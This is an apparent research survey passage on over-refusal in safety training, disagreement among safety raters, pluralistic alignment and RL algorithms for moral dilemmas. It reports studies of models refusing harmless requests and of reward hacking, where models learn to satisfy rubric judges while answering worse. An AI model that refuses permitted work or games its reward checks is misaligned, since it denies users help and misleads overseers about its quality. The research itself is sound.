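DeShortcut-Align has a separate remedy for each shortcut. For trigger words, it masks each part of a harmful request in turn and measures how much the probability of refusal changes. GPT-4o then writes a harmless request containing the most influential words, and the reward penalizes the model for refusing it. For formatting, the method trains the model to give the same safe response when it can't use the template markers.

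The researchers tested the remedies separately in GRPO:

- **Harmless requests only:** over-refusal fell from 74.3% to 28.7%, but the loss of defense without the template grew from 6.5 to 12.9 points.
- **Consistency without the template only:** that loss shrank to 2.6 points, but over-refusal stayed at 70.0%.
- **Both:** over-refusal was 31.0% and the loss was 3.6 points.

Dependence on formatting therefore explains little of the over-refusal. Trigger words explain more, but including harmless examples mattered more than which words they contained. In supervised training, harmless requests built around randomly chosen words lowered over-refusal from 48.7% to 35.3%, while requests built around the most influential words lowered it to 28.0%. The random words gave about two-thirds of the benefit but reduced the defense rate more.

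### Narrow data, shortcuts or lost diversity?

Narrow training data, shortcuts in the reward and lost diversity could each produce a model that gives the same refusal to anything that looks dangerous. According to *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026), existing remedies do little to explain why models trained on correct labels still refuse harmless requests. Experiments that change one factor at a time offer the best evidence about the cause.

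The strongest case for narrow data comes from *Reasoning Structure Matters for Safety Alignment of Reasoning Models* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026), in which models were trained to restate a request, judge whether it was harmful and then either answer or stop. For every harmful request, the reasoning ended with the same template, "Therefore, no further consideration is necessary for this instruction." Increasing the training set from 500 to 3,000 examples cut a 7-billion-parameter model's refusals of harmless XSTest prompts from 71.6% to 2.4%, while harmful responses rose only from 7.2% to 10.4%. The model had learned to tell harmful requests from harmless ones while still using a stock refusal.

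They also varied the number of harmless examples in their standard set of about 1,000. The table gives percentages for the same model.

| Harmless examples | Harmful responses | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.3 | 84.4 |
| 10 | 5.6 | 78.0 |
| 50 | 11.2 | 51.6 |
| 100 | 14.3 | 31.6 |
| 500 | 73.4 | 2.0 |

Here, wrongful refusals fell but harmful responses rose, so changing the balance of examples mostly changed how readily the model refused. Training on the set of 3,000 examples did better on both measures than training on the standard set with 100 harmless examples. In and colleagues suggest that wider coverage of harmful and harmless requests taught the model to judge harm more accurately.

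Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, offer an explanation for why narrow data has this effect. A training update on one prompt x also changes the model's response to another prompt x′:

change in P(refusal | x′) ∝ K(x′, x)

K measures how similar the two prompts are in their effect on the model's parameters. Suppose a harmful training prompt has a similarity of 0.8 to a question about how to "kill" a Python process, and 0.1 to a question about hurricanes. An update on the harmful prompt that makes the model 1 point more likely to refuse the hurricane question would make it 8 points more likely to refuse the Python question.

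In experiments by Lu and colleagues, models that learned to refuse harmful prompts also refused more harmless prompts that looked harmful. Two larger models came to refuse more than 90% of harmful prompts, but also over 20% of the harmless ones that resembled them. The similarity between the two kinds of prompt stayed high throughout training. When the researchers first trained the models to represent the two kinds differently, later safety training caused less over-refusal. This supports similarity as a cause of over-refusal, an explanation that doesn't depend on any loss of diversity.

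The effects of shortcuts in the reward are hard to separate from the effects of narrow training data, because refusing everything works as a shortcut only when none of the training prompts give the model a reason to answer. The harmless requests in DeShortcut-Align changed both the data and what the model could learn from the reward.

The evidence for lost diversity is mixed. Varied wording reduced over-refusal in *Refuse without Refusal*, but request-specific responses made no difference on XSTest in the NEST experiment. Both tests varied the wording or content of responses across prompts, but neither measured whether a model had stopped producing different verdicts or reasons for the same borderline request, which is the loss the third link is about. Over-refusal may also cause uniform responses, since a model that refuses nearly everything rarely writes anything else.

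### What carries over to self-rewarded models

Refusals spread between similar prompts regardless of who sets the reward. If self-rewarding strengthens refusals of harmful requests, the same updates should make the model more likely to refuse harmless requests that resemble them. SIRL's developers saw occasional refusals of harmless questions as training went on.

Adding harmless requests to the training set, the most successful remedy for over-refusal, may not carry over to self-rewarded training, because it helps only if the training favors answering them. Suppose a model refuses a harmless request in five of eight rollouts. An outside judge that rewards helpful answers would give each answer an advantage of +1.29 and each refusal −0.77. A majority vote over verdicts would reverse the signs, giving each refusal +0.77 and each answer −1.29. Training on this request would therefore reduce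 over-refusal with the outside judge but increase it with the majority vote. A confidence reward would also favor the refusals if the model wrote them with less uncertainty than the answers.

Self-rewarding might nevertheless make safety behavior more durable. In a preference-training test, Zhang and colleagues selected from responses that were already safe. After further training on harmless instructions, a model trained on the most predictable safe responses gave harmful responses 58.6% of the time, compared with 65.8% for one trained on the least predictable. A confidence reward also favors predictable text, which may be a stock refusal in a model that already has safety training. Fixed refusals were unfamiliar to the pretrained models in the main NEST experiments. SIRL could therefore produce refusals that persist through later training better than those experiments suggest, but wrongful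 refusals might persist as well.

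## Cases on which people disagree

Studies of refusal usually score a model against labels for whether a request or response is harmful. On contested cases, the label depends on who assigned it. A model that settles on one verdict for such a case will be consistent, but many informed people will think the verdict is wrong.

### How often safety labels conflict

*DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) contains an unusually large number of ratings per conversation. Testers tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something unsafe in 350 conversations, and raters in the United States judged the chatbot's last reply in each. The researchers removed 19 raters for poor work, leaving 104 who had each rated every conversation. A rating counted as unsafe if the rater answered "yes" to any of 16 questions about harm, bias, misinformation and similar problems. Just over 60% of the ratings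 were safe, 33% were unsafe and 6% were unsure.

Those totals don't show how often people disagreed about the same conversation. Safety experts' label differed from the raters' majority label on 34% of the conversations. In 30%, only the experts called the reply unsafe, and in 4% only the majority did. Raters were more lenient even though a single "yes" was enough to make a rating unsafe. The rate of disagreement is probably lower in ordinary use, because these conversations came from deliberate provocation.

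Language models also disagree about safety. Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, had five models label responses about drugs and weapons from the safety dataset BeaverTails. Each pair of models disagreed on 10% to 20% of the responses. At that rate, replacing one judge with another would change about two or three rewards in a group of 16 rollouts. These disagreements aren't evidence of a conflict of values, because the models had no detailed rules to apply and some were small.

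### Error, unclear rules and conflicting values

Oesterling and colleagues distinguish three sources of disagreement because each needs a different remedy. Better training can help raters who misunderstand the task, and rewriting the rules can help when they are unclear. But when raters hold different values, clearer rules only determine whose values prevail.

To tell these apart, the researchers fitted a few simple rules to each DICES rater's labels, such as "unsafe if the conversation contains both A and B". By comparing these with rules fitted to the experts' labels, they found cases of error and of unclear rules. To find differences in values, they fitted rules to the majority labels of each demographic group and compared the groups with one another. Their examples include:

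- **Error:** some raters marked a conversation unsafe because the user had said something harmful, although the task was to judge the chatbot's reply.
- **Unclear rules:** some raters objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing, or asked a follow-up question about a harmful topic. The instructions didn't settle whether either was acceptable.
- **Values:** college-educated raters considered a reply that suggested tea for a cough unsafe, while raters with a high-school education or less accepted it.

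When the user asks about sleeping tablets without giving any context, asking why they want to know is a follow-up question of this kind. Raters could therefore disagree about it even if they all wanted the same outcome for the user.

The researchers acknowledge that unclear rules and conflicting values are hard to separate, since clarifying a rule often means choosing between values. Some of the fitted rules may reflect chance, because there were only 350 conversations. Aroyo and colleagues say that more work is needed to separate sincere disagreement from careless rating.

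Taking a majority vote treats all three sources of disagreement as noise. For most demographic groups, Oesterling and colleagues found rules that picked out conversations the group considered unsafe but the overall majority considered safe. A model trained on the majority labels would not learn about those objections.

### When experts disagree

Expert raters don't necessarily solve the problem. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three psychiatrists to rate 360 responses that four language models gave to invented mental-health messages. The psychiatrists practised together for 90 minutes, then separately scored each response from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, such as empathy and potential for harm.

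The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, roughly the share of variation in the ratings that comes from real differences between responses. It ranged from 0.087 to 0.295 across the eight qualities, and a common guideline treats anything below 0.40 as poor. However, this measure also falls when the responses are similar in quality. The ratings typically differed from their average by about half a point, which suggests milder disagreement than the low correlations do.

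People disagreed more on some of the most dangerous subjects. The average deviation was 0.60 for responses that risked supporting suicidal thoughts or reinforcing hallucinations, compared with 0.46 for responses about attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD).

Interviews suggested that the psychiatrists applied different standards. One looked first for direct harm, another for whether the response would encourage the person to seek help, and the third for cultural context. They disagreed most about whether a response made the model's limits clear. The third psychiatrist gave a high score only if the model explicitly reminded the user that it was an AI and not a professional, and scored 92% of the responses at 2. The first was satisfied if the model didn't claim to offer therapy and suggested professional help.

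A more specific rubric could have removed much of this gap, but whoever wrote it would have had to take a side. Averaging the scores doesn't avoid the choice either. If one psychiatrist gives a response 4 and another gives it 2, the average of 3 represents neither standard. The study shows that careful experts can disagree for reasons they can explain, but with only three psychiatrists, all trained in the United States, it can't show how common each view is.

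### Predicting disagreement

A model that could predict which cases people disagree on could handle them more cautiously. In *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025) tested this ability on five datasets covering hate speech, emotions in online posts, and preferences between chatbot answers.

The researchers compared preference-trained models that answered directly, the same models prompted to reason step by step, and reasoning models from the DeepSeek-R1 family, which they describe as RLVR models. Each kind came in five sizes, from 8 to 671 billion parameters. They tested every model with and without worked examples in the prompt. They also got predictions in two ways, by asking for the percentage of people who would choose a label or by sampling ten labels. This made 60 setups (3 × 5 × 2 × 2).

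If p is the share of people who chose a label and p̂ is the model's prediction, the two main measures are

distance = average of |p − p̂|

variance correlation = correlation between p(1 − p) and p̂(1 − p̂)

Suppose 40% of people call a post hate speech and the model predicts 10%. The distance is 0.30, and the variances are 0.24 for people and 0.09 for the model. Distance measures how accurate the predicted percentages are, while variance correlation measures whether the model predicts more disagreement on the items that people dispute.

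The researchers reported that reasoning models won 18% of 50 comparisons on highly disputed items, where at least a third of people had chosen the minority label. Step-by-step prompting beat direct answers in 70% of comparisons. The table shows the size of the differences when models stated a percentage, averaged over the five model sizes and five datasets.

| Measure | Worked examples | Direct answers | Step-by-step answers | Reasoning models |
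|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance on disputed items (lower is better) | No | 0.260 | 0.211 | 0.246 |
| Distance on disputed items (lower is better) | Yes | 0.243 | 0.238 | 0.264 |
| Variance correlation on random items (higher is better) | No | 0.224 | 0.235 | 0.240 |
| Variance correlation on random items (higher is better) | Yes | 0.189 | 0.228 | 0.244 |

Reasoning models' disadvantage on disputed items is smaller than the reported 18% win rate suggests. In the paper's full results, they won 11 of 50 comparisons against step-by-step answers but about half of those against direct answers, so their disadvantage is mainly against step-by-step prompting. The 18% equals their win rate against whichever of the two did better each time.

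The test on disputed items also favors models that predict a near-even split for everything. Because the minority share was always between a third and a half, a model that answered 50% every time would have a distance of at most 0.17, which is lower than every average in the table. A low distance on these items therefore doesn't show that a model can tell disputed cases from undisputed ones. Variance correlation tests that more directly. The reasoning models had slightly higher averages on it, but all the correlations were weak.

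To look for an explanation, Ni and colleagues examined 40 cases where DeepSeek-R1 and its preference-trained counterpart, DeepSeek-V3, gave very different predictions. In most of them, R1's prediction relied on the assumption that everyone would apply the written guidelines in the same way, while V3's took into account how people from different backgrounds might react. The researchers suggest that training on problems with one right answer encourages R1's approach. Step-by-step reasoning may help a preference-trained model because the model compares several readings before giving a number.

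V3 also usually predicted more disagreement than R1 did, which helps on disputed items whether or not the prediction is well founded. None of the human raters called a post that said only "DEFEND EUROPA" hate speech, but an R1 model predicted that 30% of people would, and its preference-trained counterpart predicted 60%.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of RLVR. Four of the five reasoning models were smaller models trained with supervised learning to imitate R1's reasoning traces, and R1's training used a safety reward model as well as checkable answers. In the only full-size pair, R1 was closer to the human percentages than V3 with step-by-step prompting in 6 of 10 comparisons on disputed items.

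In *SimBench*, Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025) also found little difference between these two models. Their benchmark combines 20 datasets of human answers and gives a score of 100 for a perfect match and 0 for doing no better than an even spread over the options. R1 scored 34.5 and a version of V3 scored 32.9. Step-by-step prompting raised V3's score only to 33.2 and lowered GPT-4.1's from 34.6 to 33.1, so the benefit Ni and colleagues found may be specific to their tasks.

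In 98% of Ni and colleagues' comparisons on disputed items, the percentages a model stated were closer to the human split than ten sampled labels were. This is relevant to majority-vote rewards, which depend on sampled answers, because the spread of a model's own verdicts may be a poor guide to how divided people are. But the sampling prompt asked for the label most people would choose, which would discourage varied answers.

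### Does post-training narrow the range of views?

In *Spectrum Tuning*, Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025) compared pretrained models from three families with the instruction-tuned versions their developers released. On an international set of opinion questions, they measured the Jensen-Shannon divergence between each model's answer probabilities and people's answers, which is zero for a perfect match. The divergence rose from 0.094 before instruction tuning to 0.270 after for a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model, and from 0.108 to 0.163 for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

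Tuned models were also worse at adapting to examples in the prompt, such as a person's earlier survey answers. Accuracy was significantly lower in 35 of 76 comparisons and higher in 7. Accuracy rarely fell on tests of general ability, so the models could still use examples when a question had one right answer.

Part of the loss may come from how the researchers measured the models' views. They used the probabilities the models gave to the possible answers, but Hu and colleagues found that tuned models do much better when they state percentages. A model could accurately report that the public is divided even if its own answers vary little.

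Hu and colleagues used the percentages that tuned models stated, and still found that tuning lowered scores on questions that divided people. They compared 13 pretrained models with their tuned versions and grouped the questions by the entropy of people's answers, scaled from 0 to 1. Tuning raised the score by up to 40 points where people agreed. The gain shrank steadily as disagreement grew and became a loss at an entropy of about 0.8, which on a yes-or-no question is a split of about 76–24. In a statistical breakdown of the overall effect, tuning directly raised the score by 6.5 points but lowered it by 1.7 by making the models' predictions less spread out.

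Released models differ in many ways, so these comparisons can't identify which part of post-training caused the change. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) controlled the training themselves. They trained models to always favor one side on questions about everyday decisions where cultural values differ, such as whether to put personal choice or the group first, then tested them on new questions.

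The models soon chose the trained side by default, as intended. With more training or a weaker KL penalty, they also became worse at following an explicit instruction to answer from the other side. This happened with supervised examples, DPO and reinforcement learning from human preferences.

In most of these failures, the model also failed to identify which answer matched the requested view. Further training on this task alone restored much of the lost ability and mostly preserved the default. A model can therefore have a firm default and still be able to represent the opposing view. The loss also came later when models wrote their own answers, and some could still argue for a side they no longer picked in multiple-choice questions.

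Dierking and colleagues note that reward training can turn a slight majority among human raters into a strong preference. Suppose 55% of raters prefer giving the limit in the contested tablet case and 45% prefer refusing. A standard reward model represents this as a reward gap of ln(0.55/0.45), or 0.20. With β at 0.1, the best policy multiplies the odds of giving the limit by e^2, or 7.4, so a model that began evenly split would give the limit 88% of the time.

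An agreement reward would not depend on the size of the majority. If 55% of the model's own responses gave the limit, they would earn 1 and the refusals 0, a gap five times as large. The same formula would then multiply the odds by e^10, or about 22,000. This suggests that agreement rewards could narrow a model more on contested cases than a reward model that reflects how divided people are would. But this is an inference from an idealized formula, and none of these studies tested a self-rewarded model.

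Reward training doesn't have to narrow the views in an answer. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a version of GRPO aimed at covering several human perspectives in one response. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen model trained this way covered a broader range of perspectives than larger models prompted to do the same.

Repeated training on a model's own outputs can also preserve variety. In *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* (2026), researchers repeatedly retrained a small GPT-2 model on its own text, selected by two rewards that favored different lengths. Text lengths stayed more varied the further apart the two targets were. The rewards came from outside the model, and length is much simpler than a moral view, so this is only weak evidence about self-rewarding on contested cases.

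### Predicting opinion and deciding well

A model that correctly predicts a split of opinion still needs a way to respond to it. The survey *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes three goals. *Overton pluralism* means representing the range of views that people can reasonably defend, *steerable pluralism* means adopting a particular view on request, and *distributional pluralism* means expressing each view in proportion to how many people hold it.

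Suppose 60% of experts would give the user in the contested tablet case a specific limit and 40% would refuse. A model that gave the limit to a random 60% of such users would match expert opinion, but two people in the same danger could get different answers by chance. Overton pluralism might mean telling every user what the experts agree on and explaining where they differ. Steerable pluralism would let a clinic that tries to make drug use safer instruct the model to follow its approach. A model with the loss that Dierking and colleagues found might be unable to follow that instruction well.

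A model can also match a population's overall views by simply agreeing with each user, as *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) points out. If 60% of users favor giving limits and the model agrees with everyone, its answers split 60–40, but no user hears an objection.

More varied verdicts are therefore not a goal in themselves. According to the survey, high entropy may reflect unsupported uncertainty rather than real disagreement.

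Predicting disagreement is still useful for deciding when to ask a question, hedge or pass a case to a person. Jafari and colleagues recommend human review or more cautious behavior where experts disagree most. Sorensen and colleagues suggest that an AI agent should act alone only when it has good reason to be confident about what the user wants, and otherwise ask. A confident prediction that most people would accept an answer isn't enough, because it can be correct even if 40% would object.

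Suppose an operator sends a case to a person whenever the model predicts that at least a third of experts would object to its answer. If 45% would object but training has lowered the model's prediction from 40% to 10%, nobody reviews the case. Predicting too much disagreement can instead cause unnecessary reviews. Under a similar rule for hate speech, the 60% prediction for the "DEFEND EUROPA" post would have triggered a review, although the human raters all agreed.

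Jafari and colleagues warn that passing cases on too readily can cut off a supportive conversation for someone with little access to care, while doing so too rarely can fail someone in crisis. They suggest that a crisis line could give more weight to experts whose approach suits its callers. A general-purpose assistant can't favor certain experts in advance, because its next user may be in crisis or just curious about ways to cope.

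## Moral dilemmas trained with and without a diversity method

In *Does LLM Alignment Really Need Diversity?*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) got their best results from a method that maximizes reward. They had tested whether a method that spreads responses over many good answers might work better, since people can defend several answers to a dilemma and training a model to find the single highest-scoring one seems risky. They concluded that alignment, or making a model act on human values, doesn't inherently require methods that preserve diversity. Their rewards were external, so the study is relevant mainly to the third link, whether narrower outputs worsen judgment.

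### Scoring the considerations in an answer

The dilemmas came from MoReBench (Chiu, Lee and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that scores a model's reasoning rather than its verdict. Fifty-three experts in moral philosophy wrote the scoring criteria for its 1,000 dilemmas. In about 59% of these, the model advises a person, for example on whether to eat an unappealing meal that a friend cooked out of kindness. In the others, the model has to act, for example as a research agent that could bend reporting rules to get scarce medicine to sick children.

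Each dilemma has at least 20 criteria, and a second expert reviewed every set. The criteria cover whether the reasoning identifies the relevant considerations, proceeds clearly, weighs the considerations against each other, helps the person act and avoids harmful advice. Each criterion has a weight from +3 (critically important) to −3 (critically detrimental). A smaller part, MoReBench-Theory, has 150 examples in which the model must reason within one of five moral frameworks, such as Kantian deontology or Aristotelian virtue ethics.

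Chiu and colleagues checked whether the criteria favor one side of a dilemma. For 30 dilemmas, one group of experts argued for a randomly assigned conclusion and another group argued for the opposite one. The average scores were 0.53 and 0.55, which suggests that a good argument can score well whatever its verdict. But the researchers assigned the conclusions at random and compared only the averages, so the two groups could have scored about the same even if every set of criteria strongly favored one side. GRPO compares responses to the same dilemma, so such a bias would still push a model towards one verdict on each dilemma.

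Across models, MoReBench scores barely correlated with scores on four other benchmarks, including one in mathematics and one in coding. Findings about diversity in mathematics may therefore not carry over to moral reasoning.

### Matching rewards instead of maximizing them

The diversity method in the comparison was FlowRL. Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *FlowRL*, designed it to give every response a probability in proportion to

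π_ref(y) exp(β r(y))

where π_ref is the reference policy and r(y) is the reward. A higher β concentrates the target on the best responses, and Zhu and colleagues set it to 15. Leaving aside adjustments for response length and reused rollouts, training minimizes

(log Z + log π(y) − β r(y) − log π_ref(y))²

A small extra network estimates Z, the number that makes the target probabilities add up to 1. If a response's probability is already above its target, the update lowers it, even if the response has the highest reward. GRPO without a KL penalty would keep raising that probability as long as the response scored above the group's average.

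FlowRL's target has the same form as the best policy under a KL penalty, so the two families of methods are more similar than their names suggest. A β of 15 corresponds to a penalty coefficient of 1/15, or about 0.067.

The target may also preserve less variety than it seems to. In the earlier sleeping-tablet example, giving the label's limit scored 1.00 and asking why the user wanted to know scored 0.95. Applied to these raw scores with a β of 15, FlowRL's target would raise the share of responses giving the limit from 50% to 73%. But Zhu and colleagues first divide the rewards by the group's standard deviation, which turns the gap of 0.05 into about 1.3. The target then multiplies the odds in favor of giving the limit by more than 100 million.

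A model wouldn't fully reach this target in a few hundred updates, but the calculation suggests that FlowRL preserves variety mainly among responses with equal rewards. Ties are common in mathematics, where every correct solution can earn the same reward, but probably rarer on MoReBench, where more than 20 weighted criteria determine the score.

In mathematics, FlowRL improved both accuracy and diversity. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 35.6% on six benchmarks after training with FlowRL and 32.5% after GRPO. GPT-4o-mini judged the diversity of solutions to AIME problems and gave FlowRL almost twice the score of PPO, the next best method. Zhu and colleagues didn't compare FlowRL with DAPO, the main method it was later compared with on moral dilemmas.

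### Five algorithms on the same dilemmas

Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with five algorithms. Four of them maximize reward: PPO, GRPO, DAPO and REINFORCE++, which normalizes advantages across all prompts instead of within each group. The fifth was FlowRL. The reward for a response was

reward = (weight of good criteria met / total good weight) − (weight of bad criteria met / total bad weight)

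Using GPT-5 to check every criterion during training would have cost too much, so the researchers trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model to imitate GPT-5's judgments. It agreed with GPT-5 on 87% of judgments for the public part of MoReBench and 69% for the theory part.

Each cell in the table gives the score of a single response, followed by the average score of eight responses.

| Training | Public, Qwen | Public, Llama | Theory, Qwen | Theory, Llama |
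|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.37 / 0.37 | 0.44 / 0.45 | 0.45 / 0.43 | 0.49 / 0.51 |
| PPO | 0.51 / 0.52 | 0.52 / 0.52 | 0.55 / 0.50 | 0.52 / 0.54 |
| GRPO | 0.54 / 0.53 | 0.53 / 0.54 | 0.55 / 0.54 | 0.60 / 0.57 |
| REINFORCE++ | 0.65 / 0.65 | 0.60 / 0.60 | 0.62 / 0.61 | 0.64 / 0.64 |
| FlowRL | 0.60 / 0.61 | 0.61 / 0.60 | 0.65 / 0.65 | 0.72 / 0.70 |
| DAPO | 0.67 / 0.67 | 0.69 / 0.72 | 0.76 / 0.72 | 0.74 / 0.76 |

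DAPO had the highest score in every column, which supports the narrow claim that the diversity method had no overall advantage. But FlowRL beat both PPO and GRPO in every column, so the results don't show that maximizing reward is generally better. On single responses, DAPO's lead was 0.13 to 0.21 over GRPO but only 0.02 to 0.11 over FlowRL, so the choice among reward-maximizing methods mattered more than the choice between DAPO and FlowRL.

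The paper doesn't report a split between training and test dilemmas. If the models were tested on dilemmas from their training, some of the gains may come from learning which answers score well on particular sets of criteria. The small judge also appears to have produced the final scores, so a method could have scored higher by exploiting the judge's mistakes.

Such exploitation is a real risk with weak judges. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a model on medical questions with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. At each checkpoint, a panel of three stronger models checked the criteria that GPT-4o-mini judged to be newly satisfied. The panel unanimously rejected 39% of these early in training and 65% by the end. Before training, GPT-4o-mini had agreed with the panel on 83% of medical criteria, so fairly high agreement at the start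 doesn't prevent exploitation, although this figure isn't directly comparable with the small judge's 69% on the theory part.

### Did the comparison vary diversity?

DAPO maximizes reward, but it also has a higher upper clipping limit, which *DAPO* (2025) introduced to promote diversity and avoid entropy collapse. *Adapt to Thrive! Adaptive Power-Mean Policy Optimization for Improved LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that DAPO also made solutions to mathematics problems more diverse. Zhang and colleagues may therefore have compared two ways of preserving diversity when they compared DAPO with FlowRL.

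The clipping limit may not explain DAPO's lead, because DAPO also removes the KL penalty, gives each token equal weight, changes how training treats overlong responses and skips prompts whose rollouts are all correct or all wrong. When its developers added the changes one at a time in mathematics training, the score on AIME 2024 rose from 30 to 50. The clipping change added 2 points, and skipping prompts added 8.

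The last change can also cause problems. *Paved with True Intents* (2026) describes a safety-classification task where a wrong label could reduce the reward to zero. In many groups, every rollout received zero reward, so DAPO kept rejecting whole batches until training ended early, while GRPO worked well. DAPO's lead on MoReBench may therefore depend on graded scores, which rarely give every rollout in a group the same score.

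FlowRL may be a weak representative of distribution matching. In *GFlowRL*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) replaced FlowRL's estimate of Z with random numbers and found that average accuracy in mathematics didn't fall. They then estimated Z from the rollouts, and solutions from this version scored 3.93 on a diversity scale from 1 to 5, compared with 2.64 for FlowRL and 1.21 for GRPO. Zhang and colleagues also call for better distribution-matching methods and more comparisons.

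The most serious gap is that the scores don't measure diversity, which Zhang and colleagues define as finding a varied set of high-reward answers to the same problem. They report no count of such answers. The average score over eight responses can't replace that count, because eight copies of one response that scores 0.67 have the same average as eight different responses that each score 0.67. The average estimates the same quantity as the single-response score, with less random error.

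Average reward is also what the other methods are designed to maximize, whereas FlowRL is designed to leave some probability on lower-scoring responses. FlowRL could therefore score lower on this measure even if it produced the intended variety. A fairer test would count the different verdicts and lines of reasoning each method produces among responses above a certain score.

### Why high-scoring moral answers look alike

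Zhang and colleagues explain their results by arguing that good moral answers are closer together than good mathematical ones. If most good answers are similar, a method that maximizes reward loses little by neglecting diversity, while one that promotes diversity also explores worse answers.

To test this, they embedded 500 high-reward responses to each of several questions from MATH-500 and MoReBench and plotted them with t-SNE, which places similar items near each other on a flat map. In all six cases they show, the mathematical solutions formed several clusters, while the moral answers fell mostly into one.

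This is suggestive, but there are only six cases, and a t-SNE map doesn't preserve distances well enough to measure diversity. The embeddings may also have the weaknesses that Lee and colleagues found in mathematics. Two moral answers that discuss the same people and risks might be placed close together even if they reach opposite conclusions. The paper also doesn't identify the model that wrote the responses. If that model had already gone through reward training, the training could have caused the clustering.

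A second piece of evidence comes from a dilemma in which a brand sends a fashion blogger an unreleased dress and offers career opportunities in return for a positive review, but the dress is poor. Zhang and colleagues compared two responses from each of DAPO, REINFORCE++ and FlowRL. The six responses differed mainly in phrasing. All of them analyzed the situation, listed the pros and cons of praising the dress or exposing its flaws, and recommended a truthful, constructive review together with a private message to the brand.

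This may be good advice, in which case the agreement does no harm. But the responses from FlowRL, the diversity method, were as alike as the others, so its lower score doesn't show that diverse answers are unhelpful. The case also leaves out the untrained models, so it doesn't show whether training created the shared template.

The scoring could itself encourage such a template. Suppose the criteria for the bare tablet question reward five things:

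| Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|
| Considers that the user may be in danger | +3 |
| Considers that the user may be a worried parent | +2 |
| Explains that tablet strengths differ | +2 |
| Recommends a practical next step | +2 |
| Explains the trade-off between helping and enabling harm | +1 |

If no penalties apply, a response that develops only the first point earns 0.3, however well it argues. One that mentions all five earns 1.0, whether it then gives the limit or refuses, so the highest-scoring responses must all cover the same five points. In mathematics, a solution can earn the full reward with one method, and adding a second doesn't increase it. Moral answers could therefore look more concentrated because of how the reward adds up their parts, rather than because people agree about what is right.

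Adding up the parts can also hide a serious omission, because a response can miss a critical criterion and make up the lost reward on easier ones (*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, 2026). In the example, a response that covers everything except the danger to the user earns 0.7, the same as one that recognizes the danger, explains that strengths differ and recommends a next step.

Mahmoud and colleagues found that models can learn to satisfy a checklist while giving worse answers, even when a strong judge is used in training. Three leading models compared medical answers from a model trained this way with those from the untrained model. They chose the trained model's answers on 86% of prompts when they used the checklist's criteria, but the untrained model's on 78% when they judged without them. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, relevant and concise. About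 90% of the weight in the criteria was for including something.

MoReBench has a similar imbalance, with fewer than one criterion in ten describing something to avoid. Zhang and colleagues' formula partly corrects for this by scaling the bad criteria separately, so that meeting all of them lowers the score as much as meeting all the good ones raises it. But the formula doesn't correct for length, although Chiu and colleagues included a length-corrected score in their benchmark.

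### What counts against the worry

GRPO's improvement is better evidence against the worry than DAPO's lead, because much of the evidence that reward training narrows a model comes from GRPO, which lacks DAPO's higher clipping limit. On the public dilemmas, GRPO's scores rose from 0.37 to 0.54 for Qwen and from 0.44 to 0.53 for Llama. They should have fallen if such narrowing always made moral reasoning poorer. Some of the gain may come from longer answers or the judge's mistakes, but the result weakens the case that reward training necessarily leaves a model with fewer considerations in each response.

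GRPO also raised scores by 0.10 for Qwen and 0.11 for Llama on the theory part, where a model must apply whichever moral framework the prompt names. Dierking and colleagues found that training a model to favor one side can weaken its ability to answer from the other. The theory scores suggest that this loss is avoidable when the reward depends on following the requested view, although the judge was least reliable on this part.

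Neither result shows that a model's verdicts were sound. A model could list every consideration in the contested tablet case and still refuse every time, and the score would hardly show it. The dilemmas also differ from most borderline safety requests, where the model has to work out who is asking and whether to help. Chiu and colleagues filtered out scenarios with harmful content, which probably removed some requests that safety training makes models refuse.

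The gains depended on rewarding additional considerations, which majority-vote and confidence rewards do not do. Self-grading against the experts' criteria would be closest to Zhang and colleagues' setup, but those criteria would still come from people.

A direct test could train two groups of the same starting models on the same dilemmas, one using the experts' criteria and the other using majority votes over the models' own verdicts. Human experts would then score both groups' responses to new dilemmas and count the different defensible verdicts and reasons. If the models trained on majority votes covered fewer considerations, the damage would come from the self-reward, even if both groups' verdicts had narrowed equally.

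## Regularizers that preserve diversity

A regularizer is a bonus, penalty or limit that keeps reward from being the only influence on training. Regularizers for diversity act on the probabilities of individual tokens, on the distance from a reference policy, or on the rewards for whole responses. Nearly all the tests come from mathematics and other tasks with checkable answers, and most used external rewards. The main exception to the use of external rewards is EVOL-RL, which Zhou and colleagues designed for majority-vote training. The tests therefore mainly concern the first link, between training and diversity, and show how much regularizers can limit the loss of diversity from reward training.

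### Entropy bonuses

The simplest regularizer adds token entropy to the quantity that training maximizes:

objective = reward objective + αH

H is the average token entropy and α sets the strength of the bonus. A fixed α is hard to choose because, as Jin and colleagues note, a large value makes entropy rise rapidly and a small one has no effect. They also tested an adaptive bonus, which applies only while entropy is below a target. Its α grows slightly after each step below the target and shrinks after each step above it.

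An exact bonus also takes a lot of memory, because it needs the probability of every token in the vocabulary at every position. Petrenko and colleagues had to use larger processors to train a 32-billion-parameter model with an exact bonus.

A more basic problem is that a bonus doesn't distinguish useful variety from varied mistakes. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* splits the entropy of a model's responses into three parts:

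H(response) = H(outcome) + p₊ H(response | correct) + p₋ H(response | wrong)

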